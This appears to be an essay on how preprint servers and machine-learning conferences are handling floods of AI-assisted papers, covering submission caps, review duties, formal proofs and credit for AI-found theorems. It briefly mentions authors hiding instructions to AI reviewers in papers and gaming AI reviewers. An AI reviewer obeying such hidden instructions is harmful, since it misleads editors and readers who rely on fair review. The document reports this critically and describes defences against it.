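According to Thomas Dietterich of arXiv, a fairly small proportion of authors send in many low-quality papers, which can delay everyone else's by days or weeks. ArXiv says it is seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope", single studies cut into several articles, and dense papers written by AI (Gault, 2026). Submissions in its artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold in two years, while those in the other categories roughly doubled.

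The limit has not reduced total submissions to arXiv. *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports a record total for October, 4.4% above September's. But October has an extra day, and submissions per day rose only about 1%, compared with an average monthly rise of 2.8% over the previous two years. The limit may have slowed growth, but monthly figures vary too much to tell from one month. Submission counts also don't show whether the limit has freed moderators' time, which is arXiv's main aim.

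One objection is that the limit is easy to avoid, because it applies only to the person who submits a paper. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to take turns submitting. Avasthi (2026), an advocate of preprints who discloses that Claude organised her complaints into a blog post, adds that a paper mill can do the same just as easily. She argues that the limit instead affects a laboratory with three papers ready after two years of work, or a student posting the chapters of a thesis.

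Her laboratory can also take turns, since three colleagues can post six papers a month between them. The student and a mathematician who works alone can't, so the limit is strictest for people who write by themselves. Most of them would have to wait a few weeks, which matters little unless somebody else is close to the same theorem. In September, only twelve hours separated the announcements by Buckmaster and Alpöge from OpenAI's.

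Avasthi would rather target the few authors who cause the trouble. But identifying them takes moderators' time, which arXiv lacks, and a flat limit doesn't require moderators to judge individual authors. Her complaint that arXiv has given no criteria for lifting the limit is harder to answer, because a stopgap without an end date can easily become permanent.

She also defends small papers, because a negative result or a single figure with its data can help another laboratory long before a finished article would. She thinks a preprint server should let authors decide what is ready to share. That is a good reason not to treat narrowness as a fault, but it doesn't reduce the number of papers that somebody has to look at.

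### Other limits on volume

arXiv had tightened its rules twice before its May announcement of one-year bans. On 31 October 2025, as Singh (2025) notes, it stopped taking review articles and position papers in computer science unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review. In January 2026 it began to require first-time submitters to find an established arXiv author in their field to endorse them. Until then, an email address at a reputable institution had been enough, according to Library Learning Space (2026). The endorsement rule makes the two-paper limit harder to evade, because a mill that wants more submitters has to get each new one endorsed.

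Conferences limit how many papers each author may appear on, rather than how many each person may submit. Under ICLR's 2027 rules, nobody may appear on more than 20 papers, or on more than one paper that has no author qualified to review. An author qualifies by having published at one of the listed machine learning, language, vision or robotics venues. If authors exceed a quota, the conference rejects papers at random until everyone is within it. If a professor has 21 submissions, the rejected paper could be a student's only one.

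The limit of 20 papers per author hardly restricts anyone, since fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded it in 2026. The chairs find it hard to imagine contributing meaningfully to 20 papers, but they chose a high number because junior researchers often can't control which papers a professor joins. They have better evidence for the limit of one. In 2026 the conference rejected a quarter of the papers without a qualified author before review, and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers whose authors were on the programme committee. Still, some papers without a qualified author were excellent, and the chairs admit that the rule, which is meant to limit low-quality papers, tempts qualified researchers to sell or give away their names.

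The quotas did not keep submissions down. ICLR 2027 received about 60,000, roughly three times as many as in 2026, according to a figure Hiemstra (2026) posted on Mastodon. The figure may include abstracts without a finished paper. Hiemstra suggests inviting speakers instead of reviewing submissions.

ICML is trying to stop authors from dividing one idea into many papers. *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, tells authors with several submissions on related topics to cite and discuss each one in the others, so that referees can see how little they differ. If a paper breaks this rule or consists of low-quality AI text, the conference may reject every submission by any of its authors, even those of a group leader who knew nothing about the violation. This is hard on innocent co-authors, but it gives group leaders a strong reason to read the papers that carry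 their names.

Both conferences also require authors to review. At ICLR, anyone on three or more papers must review at least six, and each paper with a qualified author must supply someone to review at least three. If every paper needs three reports, that person writes as many as their own paper uses. Unlike a quota, this rule makes the supply of reports grow with submissions. It can't ensure that the reports are good, and reluctant reviewers can leave the work to a model, as appears to have happened with a fifth of the ICLR 2026 reviews.

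Higher submission fees are so far mostly a prediction. The economist Deryugina expects journals to reject more papers or charge more for submissions, and Gans describes a similar forecast by Scott Cunningham, who thinks journals will be unable to tell good papers from bad ones. Suppose a publication is worth $2,000 to an author. Submitting a paper with a 2% chance of acceptance is then worth $40, and submitting one with a 30% chance is worth $600, so a $100 fee would deter only the first. But the fee works only if authors know how weak their papers are, and those who haven't read a proof that a model wrote for their paper don't know. A fee also shuts out good authors who can't afford it.

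Gans doubts that journals will need such fees. He thinks experienced economists can still tell at once whether a person has thought hard about a paper, and that people will stop writing routine papers once anyone can get the same answer from a model. His first point is less convincing after SODA, though the experts there had read only the opening pages.

### Five proposed tests of merit

Several proposals, unlike quotas, try to separate good papers from bad ones. *A new type of paper mill* (Dolores-Cuenca, 2026) describes a case that would be hard for all of them. Dolores-Cuenca imagines a mill that trains a program to find important open questions, gives those questions to AI provers, keeps the results that pass a proof checker, and sells authorship of the papers. The papers would be correct, but the buyers would win jobs and grants for work they hadn't done. Some of the experts he consulted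 thought this plausible within a few years and couldn't say how a journal would notice.

Requiring formal proofs wouldn't stop this mill, because it would supply them. A formal proof shows that the theorem is true, which saves a referee most of those 40 hours. But requiring one burdens authors whose subject has few definitions in Lean's library, and those who can't afford the models that write Lean well. Authors can also game the test by formalising a weaker statement than their abstract describes, or by proving many correct theorems that nobody needs. Nor does a formal proof help readers find the useful arguments in a paper. The group theorist Marco Trombetti of the University of Naples notes in *ProofForum* (2026) that the most valuable part of a paper is sometimes an argument on page twelve that a reader later reuses elsewhere.

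Methods reports describe how people and tools arrived at a result. ICLR announced in November 2025 that it rejects papers that rely heavily on an AI model without disclosing it, but the page-long reports that Huiberts wants remain voluntary. Avasthi wants archives to quickly approve papers that link their claims to raw data, code, version histories and records of what AI did, and to examine the rest more closely. She argues that honest researchers produce these records anyway and that faking them on a large scale is difficult.

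She is right about an invented experiment like Wimmer's, which has no data behind it. But an agent that really ran 300 pointless experiments leaves a complete trail, and the mill could sell the logs along with the paper. A proof that two people worked out on a blackboard leaves almost no trail, so in mathematics this test would delay authors who used no AI.

Talks and questions test whether authors understand their paper. Journals have no step that checks this, as Dolores-Cuenca points out, and an AI-text detector wouldn't help, because someone who buys a paper can rewrite the text. One reader of his post proposed requiring authors to supply a formal proof and a YouTube video. Dolores-Cuenca warns that a poor talk proves little, since the speaker may be nervous, inexperienced or speaking a second language. A good video doesn't prove much either if a model wrote the script. Authors can also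 paste a referee's written questions into a model, so answers to live questions are the hardest to fake.

Questioning authors would add little to the time spent on reviewing. If ICML provisionally accepted 6,000 of its 24,000 papers, and a referee who had already read each one questioned an author for half an hour, that would take 3,000 hours, less than 1% of the 360,000 hours of reviewing in the example. Waiting until provisional acceptance would also keep authors' names hidden while referees judge the papers. A buyer who studied the paper thoroughly would still pass, and could at least answer for the proof, though not honestly claim to have found it.

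Trombetti and a few colleagues built ProofForum, an open comment site where people can post AI-generated proofs and others can find gaps, repair them, point out earlier sources, explain the main idea, and eventually certify the result. He wants the site to record separately who generated a proof, who checked it and who made it understandable. It would also show what others have already tried, so that several groups don't pay for the same computation. He has posted AI-generated solutions to problems from the Kourovka Notebook, a well-known list of open problems in group theory, without checking every detail, which he says is partly the point.

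Posting an unchecked proof as a clearly labeled experiment is very different from signing one as an author. But volunteers still have to do the checking, and they will naturally choose the interesting problems. A proof without comments may be flawless, or nobody may have read it. Friends can also certify each other's proofs. ICLR reduces that risk a little by requiring members of the public to give their names when they comment on its papers.

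ICML 2026 tested AI-assisted review by placing reviewers under one of two policies, assigned at random for some of its main papers. One policy banned language models, and the other allowed limited help from them. Dudík, one of the programme chairs, reports that the choice of policy had almost no effect on decisions, scores or reviewers' confidence, although reviews under the looser policy were 5.5% to 7% longer. In an anonymous survey with 1,486 responses, 22.5% of respondents under the ban admitted to using a model anyway, and 36.5% of those under the looser policy admitted to at least one forbidden use.

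So the trial was more a comparison of two policies than of two ways of reviewing. If many reviewers under the ban used models anyway, the two groups worked more alike than intended, and the trial could have missed a real effect of AI help.

An AI model that judges papers on its own may give the same paper different scores. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) describes a University of Auckland study of nearly 14,000 AI reviews of ICLR papers, in which the steadiest model gave the same score all ten times for only 56.5% of papers. This is less inconsistent than it sounds, because even if each review had a 94% chance of giving a paper's usual score, all ten would match only about 54% of the time. Consistency also doesn't guarantee that the scores are accurate.

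The larger worry is that authors will game AI reviewers. Deryugina expects authors to learn what the algorithms reward, and thinks algorithms may be easier to manipulate than people for some time. ICML already penalises authors who hide instructions to AI reviewers in their papers. It also planned to let authors get feedback on drafts from an advanced model before the deadline. That is fair to authors who couldn't pay for one, but if everybody revises until the model finds no more problems, referees will learn as little from its approval as they now do from polished writing.

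Programs do better with questions that have a definite answer. Torres describes one called EditorCheck, which scanned 512,000 papers from the publishers PLOS and MDPI, too many for a committee to check by hand, and found more than 10,000 whose editor had recently published with one of the authors.

### Rules, proposals and evidence

| Measure | Standing in early December 2026 | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
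| arXiv's two-paper limit | In force | Submissions still rose in the first month |
| ICLR's quotas | In force for 2027 | Submissions about tripled; decisions are due on 9 December |
| Duty to review | In force at ICLR and ICML | More reports, of unknown quality |
| Limited AI help for reviewers | Tried at ICML 2026 | Almost no effect on decisions |
| Formal proofs | Voluntary | Reliable for correctness only |
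| Full methods reports | Voluntary | No comparison with papers that lack them |
| Live questioning of authors | Proposed | None |
| ProofForum | Running as an experiment | No results yet |

The only randomised trial here tested a rule about referees' tools. The limits on submissions took effect for everyone at once, so there is no comparable group of authors without one. arXiv could still gather some evidence by setting different limits in different subjects for a few months and recording its moderators' hours. ICLR's chairs plan to publish data on their quotas.

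Mathematics is also getting new money to work out standards. In October the Simons Foundation, which funds research in mathematics and science, announced a $15 million programme that includes workshops on how to evaluate AI. Anthropic and OpenAI are paying part of the cost, and Torres notes that the standards would apply to their own tools.

### Who deserves the credit

Even a perfect test of correctness and understanding wouldn't settle how much credit an author should get for a theorem that a model proved. Guo, a mathematician at Renmin University of China, proposes subtracting everything that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if the author did it by hand, and counting the rest as the human contribution. That can include choosing the problem, making the decisive observation, creating a concept, organising a theory and taking responsibility for the mathematics.

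In a report on AI-guided proofs in analysis, mathematicians argued for the rival view that a theorem is worth the same however it was found. A journal that took this view would ask only whether a result is new, correct and important.

Suppose a mathematician notices that every map she draws by a certain rule needs only three colours, and asks whether this is always true. A model proves it on the first attempt, and Lean accepts the proof. She writes the paper and discloses all of this.

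Under Guo's rule, she gets no credit for the proof. Her credit depends on whether standard tools would have produced the question. She keeps most of the credit for the paper if she saw the pattern because of a link with a distant subject, but little if she only took a known theorem about one kind of map and asked about the next kind, since a model could have done that too. Under the rival rule, how she found the question doesn't matter. The paper contains a new theorem about three-colour maps, and it would get the same verdict if she had spent two years proving it by hand.

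The two rules mostly serve different purposes. Readers who want to use the theorem need to know whether it is true and important, so the rival rule suits a journal. Guo offers his rule for judging a paper as a human contribution, so it suits a hiring committee, which wants to know what this mathematician can do that others with the same AI subscription can't. But committees use journals' decisions to judge people, and ICLR's chairs say one purpose of peer review is to help institutions allocate jobs and grants.

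Guo's rule applies the same baseline to every paper, whether or not the authors used AI, so they gain nothing by hiding it. Someone who bought a theorem from a mill would also get little credit, at least until programs can choose good questions. Some experts told Dolores-Cuenca that their students are working on this.

Its weakness is that the baseline, meaning what the tools can reproduce, is hard to measure. Someone has to run a model that can't have learned the proof from the paper, and run it without the author's hints. The baseline also keeps rising, so a proof that took a year of work in 2024 could count for nothing in 2026. Guo says the tools are strongest where there is a clear local goal, such as finding a counterexample. Mathematicians who do that kind of work would lose the most.

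Marcus Zibrowius of Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf says in *Disgusted by AI?* (2026) that mathematicians have always valued whoever proved a theorem first, whatever they say about beauty and shared understanding. Jobs go to people who prove new theorems, and hardly anyone writes a grant proposal to explain an old proof better. He tells of an eminent colleague who worked through the summer holidays to publish a construction that a model had produced, because anyone who asked the model the same question would get the same answer. He concludes that AI companies have merely taken the existing culture to its extreme.

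His evidence is anecdotal, but few mathematicians would deny the point about jobs. He goes too far when he reads the Leiden Declaration's passage on attribution as only another way of rewarding whoever comes first, because the passage also makes authors responsible for correctness. Still, his description helps explain why the three-colour paper is hard to judge. Rewarding the first proof made sense when finding one was difficult. If anyone can get the proof by typing in the question, the first person to prove the theorem is the first to think of asking, and rewarding priority comes close to Guo's rule. With a famous old problem, everybody already knows the question, so the first to solve it may be whoever gets the newest model first, usually the company that built it.
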